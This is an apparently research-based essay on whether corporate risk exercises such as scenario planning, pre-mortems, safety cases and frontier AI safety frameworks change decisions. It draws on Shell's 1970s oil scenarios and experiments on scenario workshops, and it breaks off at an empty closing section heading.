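# Do Corporate Risk Assessments and Scenario Exercises Change Decisions? The Evidence, and What It Says About Frontier AI Companies

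## What the exercises are and what counts as a changed decision

Corporate risk exercises are structured ways for companies to try to work out what could go wrong with their plans. Oil companies write scenarios, banks keep lists of their risks, and aircraft makers assemble arguments that their designs are safe. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have published policies on how they test those models for dangerous abilities. Managers usually say that such exercises guide their decisions. This is difficult to check because a company can sincerely carry out a thorough, expensive exercise and still do what it would have done anyway.

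### Four exercises from outside AI

In scenario planning, a company describes several possible futures, or scenarios, and tests its plans against each. A carmaker considering a factory in Brazil might describe one future in which demand keeps growing and another in which the currency collapses, then ask whether the factory would be profitable in both. Balarezo and Nielsen (2017), in *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, reviewed 137 articles on the method and found that its users disagree about when it is complete. Some consider it complete once the scenarios are written, which a company can do without deciding anything. Others also require managers to use the scenarios in setting strategy and to keep watching for signs of which one is coming true.

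Enterprise risk management (ERM) is a company-wide system for listing, rating and overseeing all major risks, usually with reports to the board. Its everyday document is the risk register, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a store of risks with their priorities, their owners and the plans for reducing them. One entry might rate the bankruptcy of a sole supplier as unlikely but severe, and name the head of purchasing as the owner, who must find a second source by June. Scenario planning describes a few complete futures, whereas ERM lists risks separately so that directors can compare, for example, a cyberattack with a strike.

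A pre-mortem is a much smaller exercise, a single meeting before a plan starts in which people assume it has failed and explain why. Klein (2007) describes the steps in *Performing a Project Premortem*. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons, including those that would normally seem impolitic. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have covered them all, and afterwards the project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan. In one session, a senior executive suggested that a research project had "failed" because the team had too little time to write its business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned time limits during the 90-minute kickoff meeting. The project manager quickly changed the plan to fit the review.

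A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety cases entered formal use in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and later spread to fields such as healthcare and high-rise buildings. For an aircraft engine, one claim might be that a bird strike will not bring the aircraft down. Engineers would support it with bird-strike tests, design choices made years earlier, and an explanation of why the two together justify the claim. Feakins and colleagues write that aircraft are safe to fly because of careful engineering throughout, not because they don't crash in tests. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case written merely to confirm a conclusion.

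### Frontier safety frameworks and system cards

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards or some other response. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Nine of the policies include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

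A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the document a company publishes about a model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually at release. A card might report that a new model did nearly as well as trained biologists on questions about laboratory work, and that the company therefore treated the model as past the biology threshold and added filters to block questions about dangerous pathogens.

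The two documents come at the start and end of one process, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, describes for that company. Staff test the model. If it reaches the "High" threshold, the company must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before deploying it. If it reaches the higher threshold, "Critical", the company also needs safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and can recommend approval, further testing or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership then makes the final decision. Outsiders can read the framework beforehand and the card afterwards, but most of the deliberation in between is not public.

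Safety cases are now part of this chain too, and both Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind include them in their frameworks. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases rely heavily on tests of a finished model and neglect the choices made while building it. If they are right, companies make the safety case after they have paid for training, when changing course is most expensive.

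### Three ways to use an exercise

*Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) studies how university research is used outside the university, but the terms it draws on also fit risk exercises well. Instrumental use means that a finding settles a particular choice, leading people to decisions "that would not have been made otherwise". Conceptual use means that it gives people new ideas and new readings of their situation without immediately changing what they decide. Symbolic use means that people cite it to justify a view they already hold.

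The carmaker's currency scenario could serve in any of these ways. The board might cancel the factory because of it. The board might instead build the factory, but the directors might get into the habit of asking about exchange rates and, three years later, borrow in local currency without remembering where the habit came from. Or the chief executive, having already chosen the site, might attach the scenario to the board paper to show that everyone had considered the decision carefully.

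Real cases mix instrumental, conceptual and symbolic uses. Amara, Ouimet and Landry (2004), in *New Evidence on Instrumental, Conceptual, and Symbolic Utilization of University Research*, surveyed 833 government officials and found that all three played a significant role at the same time. So showing that a company used its risk assessment symbolically does not prove that the assessment had no other use.

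Landry and colleagues also divided the use of research into six stages: the researcher sends the results, practitioners read and understand them, they cite them, they make efforts to adopt them, the results influence a choice, and finally practitioners apply them. Separating the stages helps because people often confuse them. A board can receive a risk report, understand it and quote it in the minutes, and still have reached only the third stage. Their data warrant some caution because they come from Canadian academics, who were reporting on the influence of their own work and may have overstated it.

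### Decoupling

Symbolic use can become permanent. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, used the term decoupling for keeping a formal policy for outsiders to see while daily work goes on without it. Standard theories explained formal rules and departments as tools for coordinating work, yet researchers who looked closely at organisations kept finding broken rules and decisions that nobody had carried out. The two sociologists wanted to explain why organisations kept the formal structure anyway.

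They argue that investors, courts and the public expect a responsible organisation to have certain policies and practices, and treat it better for having them. A No Smoking sign helps protect a building's owner from a charge of negligence even if no one enforces it. A company's econometric forecasts reassure investors even though "no one may read, understand, or believe them". If the plan then fails, managers can cite the forecasts as proof that they acted prudently. An unused policy can therefore win an organisation support and later help protect it from blame.

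Using the policy may cause a company more trouble than having it. General rules fit particular jobs badly, and a company that checked its work closely against its own rules would create a public record of its lapses. Meyer and Rowan therefore expected such organisations to keep inspection rare and ceremonial. They expected outsiders to accept this, since accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often find it easier to take credentials at face value than to check them.

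Decoupling doesn't require anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan thought that people in decoupled organisations commonly act in good faith and work hard to keep things running informally, and they took no position on whether the arrangement is bad overall. They illustrated their argument with examples but did not test it. They proposed experiments for others to run, such as testing whether a bank would lend more to a firm whose plans came with econometric projections.

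Frontier safety frameworks leave plenty of room for decoupling, though that doesn't show that it happens. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The frameworks use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" even for steps as large as pausing development. Several companies have since published fuller versions, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that they still sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions. Stelling and colleagues graded what companies wrote, so actual practice could be better or worse than the scores.

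California's Senate Bill 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. An awkward consequence is that vague promises become safer to publish than exact ones.

### Why proof is hard

In Klein's example of the executive and the corporate review, the plan changed soon after the meeting because of a remark made there, on a point that nobody had raised in the previous hour and a half. Few single cases give clearer evidence that an exercise changed a decision. Even without the pre-mortem, though, the project manager might have come across the review date in an email the following week. Saying that the pre-mortem changed the decision is a claim about the counterfactual, what the team would have decided without the exercise, which can be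 inferred but not observed.

Bigger decisions are harder to attribute to an exercise because more things influence them at once. In June 2025, as OpenAI's models approached the High threshold for biology, the company outlined plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing, work with outside experts and tighter security. OpenAI later wrote that its framework had guided it through that transition. It may have, since the steps match the policy. But the company also had customers, competitors and governments to think about, and it might have added much the same safeguards without the framework.

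Comparing companies that hold exercises with companies that do not has a different problem, because well-run firms may hold more of them. Balarezo and Nielsen point out that scenario planning takes money, staff and time, which largely limits it to financially solid companies, and that firms adopt it more when their surroundings grow uncertain. If firms that hold exercises earn higher profits, the profits may come from whatever allowed them to afford the exercises.

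Good outcomes are not proof either. A company can skip its tests, release the product and have no accident, while a careful competitor has one. When such accidents are rare, both companies will probably go several years without one.

It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and dismiss an exercise that mattered. Suppose a company tests a model, finds nothing alarming and releases it on schedule, as it would have done without the test. On the strict definition the test changed nothing, but it still served a purpose if a bad result would have stopped the release. An exercise that ends in a pass is therefore better judged by what the company would have done after a fail. Vague policies make this especially hard to judge. Stelling and colleagues found the wording of current frameworks too loose for anyone to predict company decisions easily, or to tell afterwards whether a company had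 kept its commitments.

### What kinds of evidence there are

The kinds of evidence below run from strongest to weakest, judged by how well each rules out other explanations for a decision.

1. **Randomised experiment.** Researchers decide by lot who holds the exercise and who does not, then compare the results. Chance spreads the well-run teams across both groups. The price is realism, since the participants are often students working on invented problems.
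2. **Before-and-after study.** Researchers record people's views or plans, run the exercise and ask again. This shows that something moved. Without a comparison group it cannot separate the exercise from everything else that happened in between, and the groups can be tiny: Balarezo and Nielsen describe one such study of scenario planning with nine respondents.
3. **Comparison across firms.** Large numbers help, and the decisions are real ones. The comparison stands or falls on whether the researchers have dealt with the differences between firms that adopt an exercise and firms that don't.
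4. **Inquiry with access to documents.** Investigators who can read drafts, minutes and emails can see what the plan was the day before the exercise and who altered it. Inquiries usually follow disasters, though, so they give a lopsided sample of exercises.
5. **Insider testimony.** People who were in the room know things that never reached paper. They also forget, hold grudges and want their own work to have mattered. Balarezo and Nielsen warn that much of the case for scenario planning rests on practitioners' accounts of their own projects.
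6. **The company's own statement.** It is useful for dates and for admissions that embarrass the company. As evidence that an exercise changed a decision it is weak, because a company whose policy is decoupled has every reason to publish the same sentence.

The order can change with the question. A good inquiry into one board may establish why it changed its mind, whereas an average over hundreds of firms is little help in explaining a single decision.

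The methods in the upper part of the list are nearly impossible to use on frontier AI companies. A dozen companies are too few for a serious statistical comparison, and none is likely to choose at random which of its models get a safety assessment. Inquiries need documents and someone with the right to demand them. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside assessments of whether developers comply with their own frameworks were still limited, with little public information and no standardised external audits.

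## Shell's oil scenarios in the 1970s

Outsiders know about Shell's scenarios, the most famous in the corporate world, mainly from insiders' accounts. In October 1973 war broke out in the Middle East, Arab oil producers imposed an embargo, and the price of oil quadrupled. In a booklet about forty years of its scenarios, Shell (2013) wrote that its decision makers were "mentally prepared" because they had already imagined such a crisis. Business schools have taught a stronger version of this claim. *Scenario Building* (Clawson and Grayson, 1996), a teaching note, credits the method with helping to lift Shell from seventh to second in its industry.

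Pierre Wack, a French economist, joined Shell's planning department in London in 1971 and became the central figure in the story of its scenarios. Two former Shell staff, Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers, wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* (2013) that the head of planning brought him in to win the attention of the most senior executives. After he retired, Wack wrote two articles for the same magazine. In the first, *Scenarios* (1985), he claims less for the scenarios than the popular story does. He describes sets from 1971, 1972 and 1973, and thought that only the 1973 set had really worked.

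### The scenarios of 1971 and 1972

Since 1965 Shell had planned with a system that forecast its business from the oil well to the petrol station, six years ahead. The system assumed that business would continue as before. Longer-range studies then suggested that this assumption would fail, because demand was growing so fast that spare capacity would soon disappear. Only the Middle East could fill the gap, and its producers would have good reasons to hold oil back. In 1971 Shell began testing scenarios alongside the forecasts.

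The 1971 set had four scenarios: existing trends continued, exporting governments tripled their tax on oil, economic growth was weak, or coal and nuclear power took business from oil. Wack thought the set met most definitions of good scenarios because it covered a wide range of outcomes and each story was consistent. But top management could do nothing with it, and he summarises the usual reaction to such work as "So what!"

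He did not think the managers were averse to uncertainty, since they regularly staked millions of dollars on exploratory wells. But when they chose where to drill, they had geological theory, comparisons with similar rock structures, and familiar ways of spreading the risk. The scenarios described several possible futures but gave managers no basis for judging which would happen.

For the next set of scenarios, Wack's team looked at what each exporting country would want. Iran's reserves would grow for about five years and then shrink, so a sensible Iranian government would start to prefer higher prices to higher output. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but could not usefully spend the income from pumping as much as the forecasts required. No exporter had both ample reserves and ample use for the money. The planners concluded that the oil in everyone's forecasts would probably never be produced.

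Shell's planners presented six scenarios in September 1972. Three assumed that oil supply would be disrupted around 1975, when the oil companies' price agreement with the exporting countries came up for renegotiation, and differed in how the world responded. The other three assumed that there would be enough oil, and the planners built them largely to show how much would have to go right for that to happen. One of these, called "three miracles", required huge discoveries in every oil province at once, exporters willing to run down their reserves for their customers' benefit, and no war or accident anywhere, because there would be no spare capacity to make up for lost supply.

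Top management responded by extending scenario planning to the central offices and larger operating companies, and by informally warning the governments of oil-importing countries. The planners then presented the scenarios to the next level of managers, who sat through unusually long meetings and seemed to appreciate them. Over the following months, however, Wack found that "no more than a third" of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on the scenarios.

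He does not say how he counted or which centres they were. He describes the result as a shock, but it may be the strongest claim in his article. If the figure is roughly right, up to a third of Shell's important decision centres were preparing for a disruption before the embargo, so they could not have been reacting to it.

### Rebuilding the scenarios around the managers

Wack admits that the 1973 scenarios looked much like the disruption scenarios of 1972, but he now meant them to change the mental model that Shell's managers had of their business. He had come to think that managers make decisions within such a model, and that a well-documented report doesn't change it. At Shell, the model was roughly that demand grows, so the company should find more oil, build refineries and order tankers.

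The planners dropped the scenarios in which supply was sufficient and put the disruption into their baseline. They then added two "phantom" scenarios, which they considered illusions, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late. A new oil facility typically took five years to bring into service and fifteen to pay off. Managers could therefore estimate how much Shell would regret preparing for a shock that did not come in time to matter, which was the kind of investment question they knew how to answer.

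They also gave different managers different warnings. Those in exploration and production heard that they were about to lose most of their concessions. Those in refining, transport and marketing heard that their industry was about to become a low-growth one. The second warning mattered because Shell had never had to worry much about building too much capacity, since a year or two of normal growth would use up the excess. In the second *Scenarios* article, Wack (1985) recalls telling a well-known futurist that his six scenarios were "impenetrable". By then Wack also thought that six had been far too many for Shell in 1972.

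Wack writes that the 1973 scenarios succeeded because they met managers' deepest concerns. He adds that if any managers were still unconvinced, "the events of October soon made them believers". It is therefore very hard to tell how much the scenarios themselves changed managers' minds, since the oil embargo that October would have changed minds even at an oil company that didn't use scenarios.

Accounts differ even on the order of events. In Wack's account, the 1973 scenarios compared Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend, and the planners called the coming turbulence "the rapids". But Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, dates the term to a scenario book of October 1974, a year after the embargo. Michael Jefferson became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, so he did not see the earlier meetings, but he cites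 the scenario books by date and page. In the highest scenario in the January 1973 book, oil reached $6.15 a barrel. Jefferson says he had privately guessed $10 to $12 and that prices rose about as far as he expected. In May 1973 the planners issued a 38-page paper with a single, alarming scenario, which they called "an extreme assumption".

Other writers give different dates. The historian Jenny Andersson writes in *Ghost in a Shell* (2021) that work on the Rapids scenarios started in 1971, while the business journalist Art Kleiner writes in strategy+business that Wack coined the name in 1975. Perhaps the planners presented the ideas in 1973 and printed the name later. The dates matter because a warning given to managers after October 1973 could not have prepared them for the embargo. Jefferson's books do show that Shell had considered a supply crisis by January 1973, though with much lower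 prices than actually occurred.

### The decisions people credit to the scenarios

Wack's first article is far more specific about what planners told managers than about what managers then did. He says executives were reluctant to slow the building of refineries and tankers, and that Shell later decentralised further, which helped it adjust faster. Evidence on individual decisions has to come from other sources.

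**Nuclear power and coal.** If Jefferson is right, the clearest example of the scenarios changing a decision before the embargo is an investment in nuclear power that lost Shell money. In one of the 1971 scenarios, coal and nuclear power grew at oil's expense. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a design for a gas-cooled reactor. Jefferson writes that the scenario work led to the purchase, and quotes the former head of planning saying that the planners' work "resulted directly" in Shell's investments in coal and nuclear power. By 1981 Shell had concluded that it could not build the reactor profitably, and Gulf bought Shell out.

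He may not be right. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017), a historian's dissertation, cites a 1967 Shell study that already recommended diversifying as a hedge against the decline of oil. Shell had also moved into nuclear power, coal and metals in the mid-1960s, so it might have bought into a reactor business without any scenarios.

**Refining and chemicals.** Jefferson recalls that the scenario team mainly discouraged heavy investment. In the mid-1970s he persuaded Shell's chemicals planners that an apparent recovery was only customers rebuilding their stocks. In 1981 senior managers were pressing the refining planners to justify an expansion, and Jefferson, by then a planner for Shell in Europe, used a scenario called "Hard Times" to talk them out of it. The refining case is a better example than most because senior managers wanted a particular project and it did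 not go ahead. But it happened eight years after the embargo, and the account comes from Jefferson himself.

**Shipping and oil stocks.** On tankers, Wack offers only the general warning about low growth. The editors' introduction to his article credits the planners with a different decision. In 1981, it says, other companies were stockpiling oil after the start of the Iran-Iraq war, while Shell sold its excess before prices collapsed. Jefferson, however, calls Wack and his colleague Ted Newland "incorrigible optimists" who did not prepare soon enough for the later fall in prices. Jefferson's own office in Europe had issued a scenario in November 1979 in which prices rose sharply and then fell. Some of Shell's planners may well deserve credit for the sale, but perhaps not Wack and Newland, who usually get it.

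**Warnings to governments.** This evidence is better because some of it comes from outside Shell. *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022) uses Wack's papers and British government archives to trace how Shell took its crisis scenario to Edward Heath's government. Wack and others visited the governments of oil-importing countries in October 1973, and the embargo began later that month. They advised these governments to save energy, partly because seeming less dependent on oil would strengthen a country's position against the exporters. Turnbull argues that former and seconded oil-company staff then brought scenarios into British policy-making.

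Shell's management appears to have chosen to give these warnings because of the scenarios. It might have given them anyway, since Turnbull notes that other oil companies also warned governments of shortages. Andersson adds that a BP study had foreseen that the exporters' cartel, OPEC, would limit supply. The warnings had little immediate effect, and Wack concluded before the embargo that governments would react only after the fact.

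Andersson thinks much of the scenarios' purpose was to persuade Shell's own managers, Western governments and the public that the world still needed large international oil companies. Scenarios can be very useful for this even if they don't change any refinery plans.

### How the story grew

Fosbrook calls the direct link between the scenarios and Shell's strategy or profits "questionable", and traces how the legend spread. Shell insiders published accounts of the scenarios in 1979 and 1980 that did not mention Wack. Wack's own articles followed in 1985. In 1989 a publisher looking for unconventional business heroes commissioned Kleiner to write about Wack, at the suggestion of Napier Collyns, one of Wack's former colleagues. Collyns had helped found the Global Business Network, a consultancy that sold scenario planning. Kleiner later ghostwrote books by two other former Shell planners, Peter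 Schwartz and Arie de Geus. Readers who found the same story in all these books might reasonably have thought the accounts were independent.

Turnbull welcomes this debunking but thinks it goes too far, because Wack's papers show that his forecasts did influence the company. Both historians could be right, since they are partly answering different questions. Fosbrook doubts that scenarios improved Shell's strategy or made the company richer, whereas Turnbull's main evidence concerns Shell's dealings with governments.

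It is hard to tell from the archives whether the scenarios changed Shell's decisions. Former members of the scenario team gave Oxford University the only public collection of Shell's scenario records, and Fosbrook found it difficult to establish even how the planning group worked from day to day. Andersson notes that Shell paid the historians who wrote its corporate history.

Some of the most useful testimony comes from people with reasons to praise the method. In a generally admiring book that Fosbrook quotes, Wilkinson and Kupers call the evidence for a direct connection between the scenarios and strategy "circumstantial, at best". They report that some Shell staff thought the scenarios were a distraction and wasted very large sums, and that Shell nearly ended the work at least three times. Kleiner concedes that most companies that write scenarios, including Shell, struggle to use them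 to make effective decisions.

Despite its reputation, the scenario team was also limited by its own members' assumptions. Jefferson says that in March 1976 he had a hunch that opponents of the Shah of Iran would eventually overthrow him, but only one colleague on the team supported the idea. A scenario book of June 1978 mentioned a possible coup in Iran or Saudi Arabia, but Jefferson writes that Wack and Newland did not take enough notice.

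Later cases from other organisations resemble what Wack saw in 1972. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises an insider's study of NASA's Johnson Space Center. In 2006 the centre's leaders rejected scenarios in which commercial spaceflight became important and wrote their own, which kept the centre dominant. But the centre later formed alliances with industry and took up much of the role the scenarios had proposed. Chermack and colleagues also describe a review of climate scenarios at 24 large Australian companies. Many treated the work as a disclosure exercise, and only some could point to concrete changes in investment, business models or risk management.

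### Comparing 1972 with 1973

The closest thing to an experiment in the Shell story is the comparison between Wack's two later sets of scenarios. The company and the planners were the same, and the forecast was nearly the same. The planners changed how they connected the forecast to managers' beliefs and investments, and Wack reports that many more managers acted. This makes his explanation plausible, but the embargo came between the redesign and the result, so either could have produced the difference.

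Wack also designed both sets of scenarios and judged their results, and by 1985 he was advising management teams around the world on using them. His frankness about the 1972 failure makes his account somewhat more believable, but an early failure also makes the redesign look better. Better evidence would be a refinery or tanker order that a Shell manager cancelled in the summer of 1973, after hearing the new scenarios and before the embargo, but Wack's first article does not name one.

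## Experiments on scenario workshops

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes three field studies. In one-day workshops at three American transport agencies, experts judged real proposals for roads, railways and ports before and after working with scenarios. These studies are the closest anyone has come to a before-and-after test of scenarios with experienced professionals. Nobody ran such a test at Shell by asking managers which refineries they wanted before and after they saw the scenarios.

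### The freight workshops

The project used four scenarios for the future of American freight. Each agency chose the investments it wanted advice on, and the organisers invited people who knew the region well, such as owners of haulage firms, transport executives at large companies and government planners. These experts knew that the agency would use their views in planning for the next 30 years.

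A few days beforehand, the experts stated in an online questionnaire whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were in each answer. The organisers then randomly assigned them to different scenarios, with a similar mix of professions in each group, and sent each expert a brochure about their scenario.

On the morning of the workshop, each group watched a video about its scenario and discussed what freight would need in that future. Every expert then used poker chips to divide 100 points among the investments and to veto between one and three as wasteful. They filled in the questionnaire again before lunch. In the afternoon, the groups explained their ratings to one another and looked for investments that would be useful in most of the scenarios and wasteful in none. The experts then filled in the questionnaire a third time.

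The first workshop, at a state transportation department, covered 16 investments and used four levels of confidence. Between the first questionnaire and the last, 189 of 343 judgments (55.1%) changed. The second workshop, at an ocean port, covered 15 investments and used seven levels, and 198 of 285 judgments (69.5%) changed. Average confidence at the port hardly changed, from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 1 means certainty.

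In calculating these rates, Phadnis and colleagues counted any change in confidence as a changed judgment. They included experts who went from "highly certain" to "somewhat certain" that the state should build a rail line, even though those experts still advised building it. At the state workshop, yes votes fell from 274 to 249, so at least 25 recommendations flipped, or about 7% of the total. The real number may be higher, because flips in opposite directions cancel out.

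Many individual experts became more or less confident, although average confidence did not change. A magazine version of the research, MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, is less careful about this distinction. Its summary says that participants' choices "often changed dramatically" while their confidence "never wavered".

### Why the missing control group matters

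People who answer the same question twice often give different answers, even if nothing has happened in between. Suppose a port asks 100 experts whether to widen an access road and how confident they are on a four-level scale, then asks them again a week later without giving them new information. If 90 give the same yes or no, and 60% of those 90 also choose the same confidence level, then 46 of the 100 experts have changed their answer, their confidence level or both. On a seven-level scale, it is easier to choose a neighbouring level the second time. If only 40% of the 90 choose the same level, the number who have changed rises to 64.

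Those figures are invented, but they are not far below the real rates of 55.1% with four levels and 69.5% with seven. If they were right for the freight experts, the workshops would account for about nine percentage points of the change at the state agency and five or six at the port. The experts' true figures might be much lower, since experienced people may give steadier answers about projects they know. They are unknown because no group of experts answered the questionnaire twice without attending a workshop. Phadnis and colleagues write that they could not have a control group because the agencies wanted the experts' views for their planning.

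The steady average confidence is also inconclusive. If people changed their answers at random, about as many would become more confident as less confident, and the average would stay about the same.

The direction of the changes is better evidence, because random changes of mind would not tend to follow a randomly assigned scenario. For the port workshop, Phadnis and colleagues took the 288 judgments that had changed by lunchtime and sorted them by how the expert's scenario group had rated the investment. They called an investment "useful" if it received at least an average share of the points and that share was at least three times its share of the vetoes. A "wasteful" investment met the same test with points and vetoes swapped.

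| Rating by the expert's scenario group | Changed judgments | Became more favourable | Became less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 62 | 39 (63%) | 23 (37%) |
| Neither | 156 | 75 (48%) | 81 (52%) |
| Wasteful | 70 | 22 (31%) | 48 (69%) |

If the changes had been random, the three rows would have looked about the same. So the workshop probably did move some opinions.

It is less clear that the scenarios caused the change in the experts' judgments. The experts who filled in the questionnaire also decided by vote which investments counted as useful. If a persuasive railway executive had won over the group during the morning, members would have given the rail line more points and also rated it higher on the questionnaire, whatever role rail played in their scenario. Independent judges could have avoided this problem by deciding in advance which investments suited each scenario. The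 significance tests also treat every judgment as independent, although each expert supplied up to 15, so the results look more certain than they are.

Even if the scenarios did change opinions, they may not have improved them. Each group had spent the morning on one of several possible futures, and an expert who moves towards that future may be giving it too much weight. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* summarises laboratory and field studies in which researchers gave managers, executives and postgraduates a slanted picture of the business environment before they wrote scenarios. This could dramatically change what they wrote. The people who run a workshop can apparently influence its results, perhaps without meaning to.

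### Experts who were already certain

Experts who started out certain changed their minds much less often. At the port, 36.5% of the judgments that experts had first made with complete certainty changed over the morning, compared with 71.3% of all judgments. At the state workshop, 36.3% of the most confident judgments changed.

Phadnis and colleagues suggest that confident experts may discount a scenario that contradicts their views, and that scenarios for senior executives may therefore need to be highly elaborate. Wack had concluded at Shell that good documentation was not enough.

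They also mention a simpler explanation. Someone who is already completely certain that the port should build a terminal cannot become more favourable, so the scale can only record a change in the other direction. Among the judgments that were not completely certain, about 76% changed, roughly equally often in each direction. If the certain judgments were just as changeable but could move only one way, about 38% of them would have changed, which is close to the 36.5% that did. This is rough arithmetic, but it means that the limit of the scale could explain nearly the whole gap, and that the certain experts may have been no more stubborn than the others.

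### The shift towards flexible options

In the third workshop, at a federal transportation agency, 27 experts considered 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as border crossings and ocean ports. For each kind, they chose one of four investment strategies, ranging from carrying out specific projects (the least flexible) to only allocating money to that kind of infrastructure (the most flexible).

The experts chose the least flexible strategy 65.2% of the time before the workshop and 50.1% of the time afterwards. The second most flexible strategy gained most, rising from 12.3% to 23.1%, while the most flexible rose from 7.4% to 11.4%.

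This result is the closest to a change in what an agency would do, and random changes of mind would have left the shares roughly unchanged. But something other than the scenarios could have caused it. The experts had read in the questionnaire that the strategies differed in flexibility, and they had just spent a day hearing how uncertain the future was. Some may have given the answer that seemed expected, even though the researchers had promised them anonymity. A control group that spent the day discussing freight without any scenarios would have helped separate these explanations.

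The least flexible strategy also remained the most popular by a wide margin. Phadnis and colleagues suggest the experts may have thought American infrastructure was so run down that it needed immediate work in any future. Alternatively, they suggest, scenarios may have only limited power to make people favour flexibility.

### Do scenarios make people less confident?

Before these workshops, researchers had tested the effect of scenarios on managerial judgment almost entirely with students. Phadnis and colleagues found only three earlier experiments, and two of them had opposite results on confidence.

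Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, had MBA students forecast quantities such as profit margins and market share, with a range around each forecast. The students gave wider ranges after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. Schoemaker argued that scenarios counteract overconfidence with another bias, the conjunction fallacy, in which people tend to find a detailed story more likely than a single event in it. A detailed story about falling sales could therefore make an overconfident manager take falling sales more seriously.

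Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, gave 186 students one scenario, two scenarios or none, then asked them for forecasts over the next fifty years. Students who read any scenario were more confident than those who read none, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one. This is a problem for the method, because many organisations write several scenarios to prevent overconfidence in any one forecast.

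Kuhn and Sniezek's experiment had a control group and Schoemaker's did not, which is a good reason to give their result more weight. But the two results may conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different things. Kuhn and Sniezek treated a person's confidence in a forecast as separate from their uncertainty about the quantity, and found that the number and type of scenarios did affect the uncertainty. A student could plausibly read two stories about population growth, feel better informed, and still put a wider range around the forecast.

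Later work has mostly contradicted Schoemaker's findings. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people who based forecasts on one scenario were more confident and made more extreme forecasts if they had also seen an opposing scenario. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) report in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* that they could not reproduce Schoemaker's findings in a similar experiment. They count the freight workshops as another failure to reproduce them. That seems to overstate their case a little, because Phadnis and colleagues measured confidence in investment advice and never asked how likely the experts found the scenarios.

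The third student experiment, *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013), tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, a manager might approve a plan said to "save 200 of 600 jobs" but reject the same plan when it is said to "lose 400 of 600". Scenario planning reduced the bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, though the students rated their own decisions.

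### Studies inside companies

*The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016) reports on 170 people from ten organisations, although its subtitle mentions four companies. Before and after scenario workshops, participants filled in a questionnaire about how they make decisions. Scores for a "rational" style fell from 3.78 to 2.71 on a five-point scale, and scores for an "intuitive" style rose from 2.91 to 4.02. Participants also reported relying more on other people and being less likely to put off or rush decisions.

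These shifts are very large and hard to interpret. The rational score came from statements such as "I make decisions in a logical and systematic way". Bodin and colleagues see the change as a good move towards more creative thinking, but a board that paid for the workshop might not welcome it. Participants also rated themselves, and the research team had run the workshops using a method that Chermack developed. Participants who had enjoyed the sessions would have had some idea of what answers the team hoped for.

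Unlike the freight studies, this one had a comparison group of 44 people who did not attend a workshop. Their scores barely changed on four of the five styles, which makes it harder to dismiss the participants' shifts as random. On the fifth, the tendency to put decisions off, their average rose from 2.31 to 2.77. Without a comparison group, the researchers might have attributed a similar rise among participants to the workshop. But they chose the comparison group for its willingness to take part, not at random. It was also a poor match for the participants because it started with a much lower rational score, 2.97 compared with 3.78.

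Another study with a similar design, *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Organizational Agility*, found no significant change in how agile participants thought their organisation was. Null results like this may be underreported. Hodgkinson and Wright, in *Confronting strategic inertia in a top management team*, describe a scenario exercise that failed and warn that popular management writing gives the impression that these techniques always work, because so few people document the failures.

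There is less evidence on whether scenario planning makes companies more successful. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) found that firms using it grew faster and were more profitable, though Phadnis and colleagues note that stronger firms may be more likely to use it.

### Controlled experiments since 2023

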